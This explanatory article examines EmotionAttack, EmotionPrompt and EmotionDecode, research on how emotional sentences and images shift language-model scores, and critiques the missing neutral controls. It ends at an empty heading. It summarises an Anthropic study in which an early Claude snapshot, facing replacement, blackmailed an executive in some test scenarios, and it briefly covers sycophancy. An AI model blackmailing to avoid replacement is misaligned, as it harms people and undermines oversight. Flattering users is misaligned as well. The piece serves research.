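# EmotionAttack and EmotionDecode: Xing Xie's coauthored research on emotional content in generative AI

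## What is this research, and what was Xing Xie's part in it?

EmotionAttack and EmotionDecode are methods for studying how emotional content affects generative AI programs, which produce text or images on request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced both in *The Good, The Bad, and Why*, a paper with ten authors, most of them affiliated with Microsoft. Xing Xie, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research Asia, is listed last.

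A large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives) is asked to add two numbers, but the prompt, the text it receives, also contains the sentence "Your friend Bob is dead." That sentence has nothing to do with the sum and should not affect the answer. Yet with EmotionAttack sentences like this one in the prompt, the accuracy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, fell from 100% to 16% on the addition task.

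An addition like the line about Bob is an emotional stimulus, meaning a sentence, word or picture that is meant to evoke emotion and is placed beside a task that does not need it. In the paper, EmotionPrompt adds encouraging stimuli to raise a model's performance, and EmotionAttack adds distressing or strongly arousing ones to lower it. EmotionDecode is an attempt to explain these effects by averaging a model's internal representations of many stimuli and turning the average back into text. The authors liken what they found to the workings of dopamine in the human brain.

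The research concerns whether generative models comprehend emotion and why emotional content affects them. The experiments measure only whether scores rise or fall when emotional material is placed next to a task. Scores can change for reasons unrelated to comprehension, so the measurements can't answer these questions without further argument.

### From EmotionPrompt to the ICML paper

The project at first covered only emotional prompts that can improve a model's performance. In July 2023 nine of the ten authors posted a preprint (a paper released ahead of peer review), Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, which introduced EmotionPrompt. They revised it until November. In December a much larger preprint, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), *The Good, The Bad, and Why*, added EmotionAttack and EmotionDecode, and Xinyi Wang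 joined as the tenth author. On Microsoft's page for the paper, Li and colleagues call it an extended version of the EmotionPrompt work. The final text dates from June 2024, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues, published it in its proceedings that July.

Xie is the last-listed author on both papers. Xie joined Microsoft Research Asia in July 2001, is now its Assistant Managing Director, and has led research in data mining, social computing and responsible AI, according to the Microsoft Research profile page *Xing Xie*.

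Xie probably did little of the hands-on work in the emotion research. According to the contributions statement in the December 2023 preprint, Cheng Li and Jindong Wang designed the experiments and wrote the paper, while Xie, Qiang Yang and Fang Luo, a psychologist at Beijing Normal University, "reviewed and revised the paper". Such statements are brief and leave out conversations in which a senior colleague may have shaped a project, but this one is the best evidence of who did what. It is a good reason to credit the paper's claims to all its authors rather than to Xie in particular.

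### What Xie has said about psychology and AI

Xie has spoken publicly about using psychology to study AI models. The main record is two Microsoft podcast interviews. The emotion paper doesn't come up in either, but some of what Xie said is relevant to it.

The earlier interview, in Microsoft Research's *Abstracts* (2023), dates from 6 December 2023, the same month as the extended preprint. It was about *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023), a paper from a project that Luo and Xie had initiated. Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that builds tests of human abilities and traits and checks how well those tests work. Xie argued, roughly, that AI researchers usually test a model on a fixed set of tasks, which reveals little about how it will do on an untried task, whereas psychologists try to measure underlying abilities, such as critical thinking, and predict from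 those. On this view, someone who has never designed a game may still be a promising game designer if they have the right abilities.

Xie also complained that task-based testing is fragile because "even slight alterations to a test could lead to substantial drops in performance." Xie was not discussing EmotionAttack, but the criticism could apply to it, since adding a sentence about a dead friend alters the test. If models do worse after alterations in general, a drop after this one is not yet evidence that emotion caused it. Xie cautioned more broadly that assumptions psychologists have verified for people may fail for AI, leading researchers to misread the results.

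In the later interview, about a white paper of March 2025 on AI and society, Xie told Microsoft Research's *Abstracts* that AI was "becoming a social actor" and that work with social scientists was no longer optional. Xie said this work was difficult because the two sides speak different languages and move at different speeds. Microsoft Research's *Societal AI* traces the collaboration to an October 2022 workshop with experts in psychology, sociology and law. Xie chaired a closed workshop where Microsoft Research gathered specialists in psychology and education to discuss large models. The emotion paper is part of the lab's sustained effort to bring psychology into AI research.

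Xie also coauthored *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, July 2025), which examined 1,006 papers on language models and the 2,544 psychology publications they cite. Jiang, Wang and colleagues found that AI researchers often don't use the psychology they borrow very well. In a case study of research on "theory of mind" (the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others), they found AI researchers stretching the concept beyond what the original experiments covered, citing only the famous studies, misreading findings, and relying on other AI papers' summaries instead of the psychology itself.

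In one of their introductory examples, Jiang and colleagues warn against a superficial use of motivation theory in AI design that ignores human factors such as development and lived experience. Xie's earlier work, EmotionPrompt, does apply theories of human motivation to programs that lack human development and experience. But the warning doesn't name any specific work, and it would be unfair to read it as Xie disowning EmotionPrompt.

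### EmotionPrompt in brief

EmotionPrompt consists of sentences added after the ordinary instruction. The best-known is "This is very important to my career." The first preprint had eleven of these sentences, one of which combined three others. Li and colleagues derived them from psychological theories. Self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to how other people react, inspired sentences that supply a social situation, such as the one about the career. Social cognitive theory holds, among other things, that people do better when they believe in their own ability, and it inspired phrases like "believe in your abilities". The remaining theory in the 2024 paper is Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, the idea that needs ranging from food and safety up to esteem and self-fulfilment drive human behaviour. There are also visual versions for models that accept pictures. For text,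 Li and colleagues report headline gains of 13.88% on semantic understanding tasks (grasping what words and sentences mean) and 11.76% on reasoning tasks.

The theories matter less to this research than they may seem to. The first preprint did not use Maslow. In its place was cognitive emotion regulation, which concerns how people reinterpret a difficult situation to stay motivated. The authors also attributed three of the sentences to both self-monitoring and emotion regulation, so if one of those sentences helps, the result cannot favour either theory over the other. It may be safest to treat the theories as a source of ideas for sentences, and not as something the experiments tested.

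### The models, the tasks and the scores

The text experiments used the language models Llama 2, which Meta released for anyone to download, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4. The image experiments used LLaVA, BLIP2 and CogVLM, multimodal models that take images as well as text. All six belong to the 2023 generation of models, which limits how far the results apply to later systems.

The tasks come from two collections. The first, Instruction Induction, is a 2022 set of simple language exercises, including the addition task, that other researchers built to see whether a model can work out what a task is from a few examples. The second is a selection from BIG-Bench, a large pool of problems that its makers expected to be too hard for most language models at the time. The text of the 2024 paper gives a total of 50 tasks, but its task descriptions cover 45 (24 from the first collection and 21 from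 the second), the same number as in the first preprint.

A model can attempt a task "zero-shot", with only the instruction, or "few-shot", with some worked examples as well. In the EmotionPrompt preprint, Li and colleagues chose five examples at random for each few-shot test.

The two collections use different scoring scales, so their scores can't be compared directly. Instruction Induction uses plain accuracy, from 0 to 1, though the first preprint gives it as a percentage. On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 is what random guessing would earn and 100 is the level of a human expert. For example, if guessing gets 25% right on a four-choice task and experts get 95%, a model that gets 60% right is halfway between them and scores 50. A model that gets 20% right does worse than guessing and scores about −7. Scores can therefore be negative, and a score of 10, though poor, does not mean that the model got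 only a tenth of the questions right.

Percentage improvements can be misleading when the starting score is close to zero. On the BIG-Bench tasks in the first preprint, where an expert scores 100, Llama 2 scored 0.06 with the original prompts, about what it would get by guessing. With the best EmotionPrompt sentence it scored 2.05. That is a 34-fold improvement, but a gain of only two points, which nobody using the model would notice.

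The headline of that preprint was a relative improvement of 115% on BIG-Bench. The averages over all six models that it tested look very different:

| Average score in the EmotionPrompt preprint | Original prompt | Average over the stimuli | Best stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, zero-shot (%) | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, few-shot (%) | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
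| BIG-Bench, zero-shot | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

On BIG-Bench, the rise is about 4% for the average stimulus and 17% for the best one, both far below 115%. A relative gain as large as 115% presumably partly reflects starting scores close to zero. The "best stimulus" results are also hard to interpret because the researchers picked the best stimulus after seeing the scores. If a model's answers vary a little from run to run, the highest-scoring of eleven harmless sentences will usually beat the original prompt, even if emotion has no effect.

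The column for the average stimulus is the fairer test, and it shows a modest, uneven effect. In the zero-shot Instruction Induction tests, three of the six models got slightly worse, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.75% to 78.96%. In the few-shot tests all six improved, mostly by no more than two or three points. This is some evidence of a real benefit, but it falls well short of the consistent improvement on every model that the researchers claim. In a separate study, 106 people rated GPT-4's answers to open-ended requests, and the average gain across performance, truthfulness and responsibility was 10.9%.

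The 2024 paper reports 940,200 evaluations in all. A thorough check for flukes on particular questions does require many evaluations. But the total is large because it multiplies the numbers of stimuli, tasks, models and test questions, and running more questions through the same few models cannot show how other models would behave.

### Do the authors think that models have feelings?

In the 2024 paper's statement on its wider impact, Li and colleagues write that AI models do not have emotions and that the behaviour they observed reflects the models' training data. On this view, the sentence about Bob can change a model's output without upsetting the model. People wrote the training text, and they write differently after bad news than after good news, so a program that has learned to continue human text may pick up the difference. Whether this explains the result on the addition task is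 a separate question.

Li and colleagues used much looser language in the first preprint. They concluded that language models "possess emotional intelligence", and wrote that with the right sentence "the emotions of LLMs can be regulated" and their intrinsic motivation tapped. Taken literally, those phrases contradict the later disclaimer. Read charitably, they were shorthand for a change in test scores, and the disclaimer better reflects what the authors believe. Li and colleagues kept some of the older vocabulary in the abstract of the 2024 paper, where they report that AI models "can comprehend emotional stimuli".

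## Is emotion what lowers performance, and do newer models show it?

Li and colleagues attribute the losses under EmotionAttack to emotion. On this explanation, "Your friend Bob is dead" makes GPT-4 worse at addition because the sentence is distressing, or at least because it resembles text after which people write differently. Another possible explanation is that the sentence is irrelevant and gives the model something besides the sum to respond to. In that case, a neutral sentence such as "Your friend Bob is a dentist" might have done just as much harm.

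Both explanations predict a drop in the score, but a neutral control could distinguish between them. The control would be an added sentence or picture that has no emotional content but is otherwise as similar as possible to the emotional one. If remarks about Bob's dentistry lowered GPT-4's accuracy on addition to 20%, close to the 16% under the attack sentences, emotion would account for almost none of the loss, whereas if accuracy stayed at 95%, emotion would account for nearly all of it. Li and colleagues' text materials include five neutral sentences, which can serve as a control for text if they are as unrelated to the task as the attack sentences, but not for pictures.

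### The paper's own side experiments

EmotionAttack also has a picture version, in which a multimodal model receives an emotional image beside a written task. The stated baseline is a small black picture, presumably a stand-in for having no picture, and it is fine for that purpose. But it contains no people, animals or objects, so a photograph of a weeping child differs from it in many ways besides sadness. A photograph of something ordinary, like a kettle or a parked car, would make a fairer baseline.

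One of the side experiments happens to come close to a better comparison. A picture of a crying baby lowered the score from a baseline of 0.54 to 0.35, and a picture of a contented cat lowered it to 0.41. So about two thirds of the drop seen with the baby also occurred with a picture that is unlikely to upset anyone. The remaining 0.06 might be due to distress, or to any other difference between the two pictures.

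Li and colleagues can partly explain this, because they built EmotionAttack on the idea that strong emotional arousal (how stirred up a person is, whether pleasantly or not) can impair people's performance, as bad life events can. Great joy could then do harm too. This fits another of their experiments, in which very happy scenes lowered a score of 0.54 to between 0.34 and 0.43, about as much as the crying baby did. But if arousal is the cause, calm pictures should lower the score less than exciting ones, and the experiment with the cat shows no clear link between a picture's arousal and the size of the loss. A simpler explanation that fits both experiments is that any picture with something in it lowers the score.

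In a further test, Li and colleagues added taunts meant to cause anxiety, such as "Everyone else managed to do it; why can't you?", and the score rose from 0.67 to about 0.74. This counts against the simplest distraction explanation, since an irrelevant addition should not help. It is also a problem for the emotional explanation, because anxiety is unpleasant and arousing, so under the theory behind EmotionAttack it should lower the score. A little anxiety does motivate people, but emotion is then used to explain a fall after distress or joy and a rise after anxiety or encouragement. If there is a psychological theory for every outcome, it's hard to say what result would have counted against emotion as the cause.

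The most puzzling result is that each model has exactly the same Instruction Induction score for all six emotions used in the picture attacks. If the emotion a picture evoked mattered, the scores would probably differ at least slightly. The presence of a picture may have been all that affected these models, their replies may have failed in some uniform way, or someone may have copied a value across the table by mistake. In any case, these scores don't support the idea that particular emotions have particular effects.

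The paper's case studies include model answers under EmotionPrompt but none under EmotionAttack, so readers can't tell wrong answers from replies that the scorer couldn't parse. This matters a lot for the addition task, because it is hard to believe that GPT-4 lost the ability to add two numbers. It may have offered condolences without doing the sum, or given the right total in the middle of a sympathetic paragraph, where an automatic scorer missed it.

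If that is what happened, emotion does matter, though not by impairing GPT-4's abilities in the way that distress can impair a person's. A friend's death calls for a response in a way that a friend's profession doesn't, so GPT-4 would have responded to the death instead of the problem, even though it could still do the arithmetic. Publishing a few dozen of its replies would probably settle this.

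### Insults that raise scores

The result with the taunts led to a separate paper. *NegativePrompt* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested ten discouraging sentences, including the three taunts from the earlier experiment, on five language models and 45 tasks. Cheng Li and Jindong Wang are among its five authors, but Xie is not. The researchers based the sentences on theories about how people react to inner conflict, comparison with others and stress. They hypothesized that a model, like a person stung by criticism, would do better.

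They report relative gains of 12.89% on Instruction Induction and 46.25% on the BIG-Bench tasks. Those figures match the gains from the best of the ten sentences, chosen separately for each task once the scores were known. The best-stimulus results for EmotionPrompt had the same weakness. The averages over all ten sentences are less impressive. With instructions written by people, they were:

| Average over five models | Original prompt | Average of ten insults or complaints | Best sentence for each task |
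|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, zero-shot (%) | 56.08 | 54.37 | 62.03 |
| Instruction Induction, few-shot (%) | 59.47 | 64.15 | 67.62 |
| BIG-Bench, zero-shot | 14.31 | 14.96 | 18.37 |

Without worked examples, the typical discouraging sentence slightly lowered scores on the simple tasks. Vicuna, an open chat model, lost more than four points, while GPT-4 gained less than half a point. With worked examples, the typical discouraging sentence raised the scores of all five models, by 4.7 points on average, which seems too consistent to be luck.

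But encouragement had a similar effect in the EmotionPrompt preprint, where all six models also improved in the few-shot tests and showed little or no average gain in the zero-shot ones. If "believe in your abilities" and "Perhaps this task is just beyond your skill set" both help in the same setting, whether the emotion is positive or negative can't be what matters. Almost any sentence placed between the instruction and the examples might help a little, perhaps by marking where one stops and the other starts. Wang and colleagues could have tested this guess with ten neutral sentences, but they compared their stimuli with the original prompts and with instructions written by a program instead.

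Wang and colleagues looked for a mechanism. They had Flan-T5-Large, a small model from Google, classify 100 movie reviews as positive or negative, and estimated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the output. Words like "never", "challenging" and "boredom" contributed noticeably, and they conclude that negative words strengthen the model's grasp of the task. This is weak evidence. Words in a neutral sentence would contribute something too, and classifying reviews is a particularly poor test because the model needs to pick up on emotional words to do it.

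Wang and colleagues got a more informative result in a different experiment, where they gave ChatGPT two or three of the insults at a time on seven tasks, including addition. ChatGPT's accuracy on addition was 100% under every combination, whereas the attack sentences made GPT-4 get most sums wrong.

The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that a negative tone might do little harm to arithmetic while a competing topic does a lot. All ten discouraging sentences are about the task, describing someone as bad at it, late with it or bored by it, whereas a sentence about Bob's death introduces a different topic. This would also explain how taunts could leave scores unchanged or even raise them while other emotional additions lower them.

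The meaning of the sentences may also affect how cautiously models answer. Wang and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that checks whether models repeat common falsehoods. Averaged over the ten sentences, the share of Vicuna's answers that were true rose from 39% to 47%, but the share that were informative fell from 31% to 21%. ChatGPT's results moved the same way, but by much less. "I don't know" is true but uninformative, so the models plausibly hedged more. Wang and colleagues also suggest that negative prompts make models more cautious. A model that has just received the sentence "It's clear you're out of your depth here" might well respond less confidently, because people tend to do so in the conversations found in human writing. This would be a real effect of the words, but it wouldn't require the model to be anxious.

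### Six emotions on later models

All of the evidence so far comes from models of 2023 or earlier. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (April 2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues ran a cleaner test on newer ones. They put a short emotional sentence before each question and kept everything after it the same. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote these sentences to express happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. An angry one was "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" The questions came from six benchmarks covering school mathematics, general reasoning, medical exams, reading, everyday knowledge and social situations. The main models were Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, which anyone can download. The researchers set them to always pick the most probable next word, which removes most of the random variation between runs.

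Most of the differences were close to zero. Performance hardly changed on medical questions and school mathematics, and tended to fall slightly on everyday-knowledge questions. Results varied most on questions about social situations, but not in any consistent direction, and the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. It makes some sense that an emotional remark would interfere more with a question about what somebody is feeling or intending than with an arithmetic problem.

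The results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also include GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. They allow a comparison between adding an emotional sentence and rewording the problem itself:

| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | No emotion | Emotional sentence in front, lowest to highest of six | Reworded question, lowest to highest of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97 | 94.62 to 95.42 | 88.36 to 93.47 |
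| GPT-OSS | 94.67 | 92.87 to 94.90 | 86.96 to 92.19 |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.00 | 94.62 to 95.12 | 87.18 to 93.32 |
| Qwen3 | 93.93 | 93.74 to 94.15 | 86.66 to 92.65 |

Putting an angry sentence before the question lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy by 1.8 points, the largest drop from any sentence placed there. Moving the sentence to the middle or end of the problem made little difference. Rewording the problem lowered accuracy in every case, by between one and eight points. This is what one would expect from Xie's complaint about fragile tests, and it suggests that rewording a question does more harm than adding an emotional sentence to it.

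The rewordings also have the control problem, though. Each emotion has its own rewording, and the one for surprise lowered scores the most for all four models, by roughly seven points. Surprise itself could be the cause, or a surprised retelling of a word problem could be more likely to garble a quantity. A plain rewording without emotion would have distinguished these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues report none.

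The missing neutral control matters much less for the added sentences, because when an emotional sentence changes almost nothing, there is little effect to attribute to either emotion or distraction. The two could cancel out, but it would be a strange coincidence for that to happen across several models and emotions. The newer models' high scores on these problems can't be assumed to have protected them, since GPT-4 also had a perfect score on addition before the attack sentences were added.

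Zhao and colleagues also checked the objections that the sentences were too mild and that machine-written sentences might lack something human ones have. On the medical questions, they varied the strength of each emotion, for example using "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and found only a slight downward trend as the wording got stronger. Four graduate students then wrote their own sentences for a sample of medical questions, of which 219 could be scored, and Qwen3 did about equally well with human-written and machine-written sentences.

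The original finding may still apply to newer models, because Zhao and colleagues tested something milder than EmotionAttack. Their sentences express the user's own feelings, mostly about the question or the assistant, whereas EmotionAttack tells the model about a disaster. Someone who says "I feel like crying over this mess" and then asks a question obviously still wants an answer, but it's less obvious what someone wants when they announce a death and then give two numbers. The generated sentences were also short (the instructions asked GPT-4o for five to eight words), and there were no pictures. The experiment suggests that newer models are robust to an emotional tone in short text, but it didn't test whether bad news or emotional pictures would still lower their performance.

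Zhao and colleagues think emotion carries some useful signal. They trained a small program, EmotionRL, to pick one of the six emotions for each question, and its choices did at least as well as the average fixed emotion on all five benchmarks where they tried it. They take this as the clearest evidence that the variation between emotions is more than noise. They may be right, but a program choosing among six different neutral sentences might do as well, since any change of wording will change the answers to some borderline questions, and a program may learn which ones. The comparison shows that choosing an addition to suit the question can help, but not that the emotion in the addition is what helps.

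### Flattery and toxicity

Emotional language could affect more than accuracy. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (April 2026), Patel, Liang and colleagues studied its effects on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and toxicity, meaning abusive or offensive language. They wrote 17 prompts expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, generate 415 more. They tested the same model.

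Emotional text barely changed accuracy on factual questions. The biggest change was a rise from 91% to 93% with encouragement written by people, while anger lowered accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. Even the larger change is doubtful because the baseline scores, which involve no emotional text, vary by more than that, from 89% to 93% across the conditions.

To measure sycophancy, Patel and colleagues asked for feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without an emotional addition. GPT-4o mini then judged which of the two responses was more positive, with a score of 0.5 meaning no difference. Model-generated encouragement raised the score to 0.73 for mathematics, and joy raised it to 0.66 for arguments. They conclude that positive emotion makes the model more sycophantic, while negative emotion makes very little difference.

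Their own numbers only partly fit that conclusion. Human-written encouragement gave scores below 0.5 for both mathematics and poems. The largest shift came from a negative emotion, with model-generated insecurity lowering scores to between 0.22 and 0.27. This is odd if sycophancy means going easy on people, because a flatterer would most want to reassure an insecure user. The model may have just matched the mood of the message. Judging which reply sounds more positive also doesn't separate sycophancy, such as calling a bad proof good, from kindly saying that the proof is bad.

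Toxicity scores fell by less than 2% under all four emotions, including anger. When opposite emotions have the same effect, the likely cause is again something they share. Patel and colleagues describe having GPT-4o mini rate each prompt with and without the emotional text. If it was rating the prompts, adding a harmless sentence would dilute an offensive snippet whatever emotion the sentence expressed. They acknowledge that using one model to write the prompts, answer them and judge the answers is a serious limitation, and that without significance tests their small differences may mean nothing.

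Emotion may have larger effects in other settings, and Zhao and colleagues mention long conversations, open-ended writing and safety-sensitive dialogue as places to look. A small average change on exam questions does not show that a model's safety training holds up under sustained emotional pressure.

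## What does EmotionDecode do, and does it explain the effect?

Test scores can show that an emotional stimulus changes a model's answers, but not why. To look for a reason, Li and colleagues examined the inside of one model, Llama-2-13b-Chat. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each as an embedding, a long list of numbers that its 40 layers revise in turn. It uses the last layer's output to predict the next token.

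EmotionDecode starts by running every stimulus in a set through the model and recording its embedding at a chosen layer. If there are N stimuli with embeddings e₁ to e_N, the average is

m = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

In the December 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the 21 text stimuli for EmotionPrompt and, separately, those of the 36 for EmotionAttack. If each embedding had only two numbers, stimuli at (2, 6) and (4, 0) would average to (3, 3).

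The next step turns the average back into text, presumably by finding the tokens that match it best. Li and colleagues call this text a meta prompt. The EmotionPrompt string from layer 39 begins "llamadoagneVerprisefuncRORaggi", and the one from layer 40 contains "desktop", "politician" and "album" among many fragments. These strings are unreadable, which isn't surprising, since the average of "This is very important to my career" and "believe in your abilities" needn't be close to any sentence. Finally, Li and colleagues put the meta prompt beside a task, in place of the usual stimulus, and measured the score.

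### Unreadable prompts that raise scores

The meta prompts made from encouraging sentences raised scores. Those from deeper layers worked better, and those from the last layer consistently worked best. Li and colleagues report the same pattern for EmotionAttack, so meta prompts from the last layer presumably did the most harm there. The meta prompts came from Llama 2 but also worked on GPT-4. For pictures, Li and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each type of image separately and tested the averages on LLaVA.

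From the pattern across layers, they conclude that whatever makes the stimuli effective is probably in the final layer. Poor decoding could also explain the pattern. A model only has to turn embeddings into words after its last layer, so decoding an earlier layer tends to give a worse translation. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 46 layers. For internal directions that stood for particular emotions, Hollowell checked how highly each emotion's own word ranked among 256,000 tokens. The median rank improved from about 20,200 at layer 21 to about 3,900 at layer 24. If Llama 2 behaves similarly, meta prompts from early layers might do badly just because they were decoded badly.

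The transfer to GPT-4 is the most interesting result, and I think it is awkward for the psychological explanation.

GPT-4 received only the text of the string, and a person wouldn't recognise a string containing "politician" and "album" as encouragement. If it helps about as much as "believe in your abilities", theories of human motivation aren't needed to explain the gain.

The string might still carry some trace of encouragement that models pick up and people can't. Testing this would require a neutral control, a garbled string made by averaging and decoding neutral sentences in the same way. The neutral stimuli that Li and colleagues list are ordinary sentences, such as one about an encyclopedia, so they differ from the meta prompts in readability as well as emotion. Without the matching control, a gain from "llamadoagneVerprise" could be due to encouragement, or almost any odd string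 in that position could produce it.

### The reward area and the punishment area

Li and colleagues explain the results with two regions in embedding space. In an appendix, they define the "reward area" as a semantic area containing all the prompts that can raise a model's performance, and the "punishment area" as one containing all those that can lower it. They say both areas are continuous, so any vector (list of numbers) in either area should work like EmotionPrompt or EmotionAttack, respectively.

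This definition makes the explanation circular. "Believe in your abilities" raises scores because it is in the reward area, and it is in the reward area because it raises scores. The reward area could explain the effect only if it had some other feature that researchers could identify before measuring any scores.

The claim about continuity goes beyond the definition and could be false, but Li and colleagues assume it. It is also too weak for their method. A ring is continuous, yet the average of points spread evenly around it falls in the hole in the middle. Averages are only sure to stay inside an area if it is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

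The success of the meta prompts is weak evidence that the reward area is convex. Decoding replaces the average with a string of actual tokens, whose embedding may be far from the average, so the string could score well even if the average would not.

Li and colleagues are also somewhat unclear about what kind of thing the reward area is. They define it as a collection of prompts, but they also place it in the model's final layer. Every prompt passes through every layer, so a collection of prompts can't be in one of them.

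### Attention and dopamine

In the same appendix, "dopamine" refers to the meta prompt made from EmotionPrompt. Li and colleagues chose the name because the meta prompt changes the model's attention weights, which they compare to dopamine changing electrical potentials in the brain. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes as the model processes another one. They published maps of these weights and report that both EmotionPrompt and EmotionAttack draw more attention.

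Any added sentence that gets attention changes the attention weights, because each token's weights over the text always add up to 1. If the added sentence gets a total weight of 0.2, only 0.8 remains for the task. This would also be true of an unemotional sentence, such as one about Bob's dentistry. And if encouraging and distressing sentences both draw attention, attention alone can't explain why encouraging ones raise scores and distressing ones lower them.

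The analogy also doesn't fit what dopamine is thought to do.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) describes the neuroscience account that dopamine neurons encode reward prediction errors, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. A meta prompt can't carry this kind of signal because it is the same string whether things are going better or worse than expected.

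Xu and colleagues looked for something closer to it. They stopped a model after each paragraph of its reasoning, had it finish the problem many times from there, and used the share of correct answers as the value of that point. If a paragraph raises the chance of success from 30% to 80%, the prediction error is about +0.5. They found a small set of artificial neurons whose activity predicted these errors and called them dopamine neurons.

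Xu and colleagues also found "value neurons", which predict whether the model will succeed. When they switched off 1% of the neurons in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% if they chose value neurons, but only to 74.6% if they chose neurons at random. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with neurons that are unusually active anyway. Their work concerns correct answers, not emotion, so it doesn't support EmotionDecode. But they did define their signal independently of the effect they wanted to explain.

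Li and colleagues would probably accept some of these criticisms. They write that EmotionDecode is "only one possible explanation", and that the role of dopamine in human emotion is itself an assumption. They are less cautious in the abstract, where they write that EmotionDecode "reveals" that models comprehend emotional stimuli in a way akin to dopamine. They also suggest, more modestly, that models learned patterns linking emotion and performance from human writing. That explanation doesn't depend on dopamine or a reward area, and later research makes part of it more plausible.

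### Emotion vectors in Claude

The average of 21 encouraging sentences contains encouragement, but also everything else the sentences share, such as being short, in English and about the task. EmotionDecode has no step that removes these other features. Anthropic researchers dealt with this problem in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026), a study of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

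They had Claude write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. Hollowell, who later repeated the procedure, describes the two corrections that followed. The first subtracts the average over all the emotions. If m_e is the average activity for stories about emotion e, the emotion vector is

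v_e = m_e − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₇₁) / 171

The first correction removes whatever all the stories have in common. The second removes the main directions in which the model's activity varies on emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors decode into much more sensible words than the meta prompts do. Claude's vector for guilt, for example, promotes "guilt", "conscience" and "shame".

The researchers then looked for the directions along which the 171 vectors differ most. The main direction had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, and the next had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal, where 1 is a perfect match. The vectors don't respond only to emotional words. When a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, even though only the number in the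 message changed.

Anthropic tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity and observing what changes. Steering with pleasant emotions while Claude processed a description of an activity made it more likely to choose that activity. In another experiment, Claude played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of such scenarios. Steering with "desperate" raised that rate, and "calm" lowered it. The released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

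This is much better evidence than EmotionDecode that emotion-related representations can affect what a model does, but it doesn't support a division into reward and punishment areas. Reducing the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, so an unpleasant emotion was apparently restraining the model. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger led the model to expose the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. Whether an emotion helps or harms seems to depend on the emotion, its strength and the situation.

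### Do other models have them?

Other researchers have looked for the same structure in open models. Hollowell used Gemma 2 27B before any training as an assistant, with 205,200 new stories written by Claude. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with only nine stories per emotion from each of two story-writing models. The correlations with human ratings were:

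| Model | Valence | Arousal | Steering tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.81 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B (Hollowell) | 0.72 | 0.67 | No |
| Apertus-8B (van der Ben and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.45 | No |
| Gemma-4-E4B (van der Ben and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.41 | No |

The figures for the two small models are the highest across all layers and both sets of stories, so they make the models look somewhat better than they are. Valence still replicates well, but arousal is less reliable. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it only appeared with the full list of emotions and in the later layers. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, it never exceeded 0.21 with the stories that Apertus wrote. This matters for EmotionAttack, which relies partly on arousal.

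The results from Gemma 2 also suggest that much of the structure comes from ordinary text, since that model had no training as an assistant. The correlation with valence was already 0.48 in its fixed token embeddings, before the first layer. Emotion is strongest at different depths in different models, so a general rule that the deepest layers matter most seems unlikely. In Gemma-4-E4B, the match with valence peaked at layer 16 of 42 and then collapsed, while in Apertus it emerged only in the second half of the layers.

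Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, did test causes in an open model, Llama-3.2-3B. They used GPT-4o mini to generate 480 descriptions of everyday events without emotional words, and had the Llama model respond to each with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. They then subtracted the model's average activity across the six responses from its activity for each one, which left a direction for each emotion. When they added a direction to the model's activity without telling it to express an emotion, the response expressed the intended emotion 91% of the time. Adjusting the neurons and attention components that contribute most to an emotion raised this to 99.65%.

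Asking the model for an emotion worked about 99% of the time, so the experiment is valuable for identifying the parts of the model involved. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that emotions in these models are stable internal mechanisms and "not mere surface reflections of training data". The contrast seems unnecessary, because a model can learn a stable mechanism from its training data. More importantly here, they measured whether the responses sounded emotional, which doesn't show whether emotion affects the model's accuracy on tasks such as arithmetic.

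### Emotions or situations?

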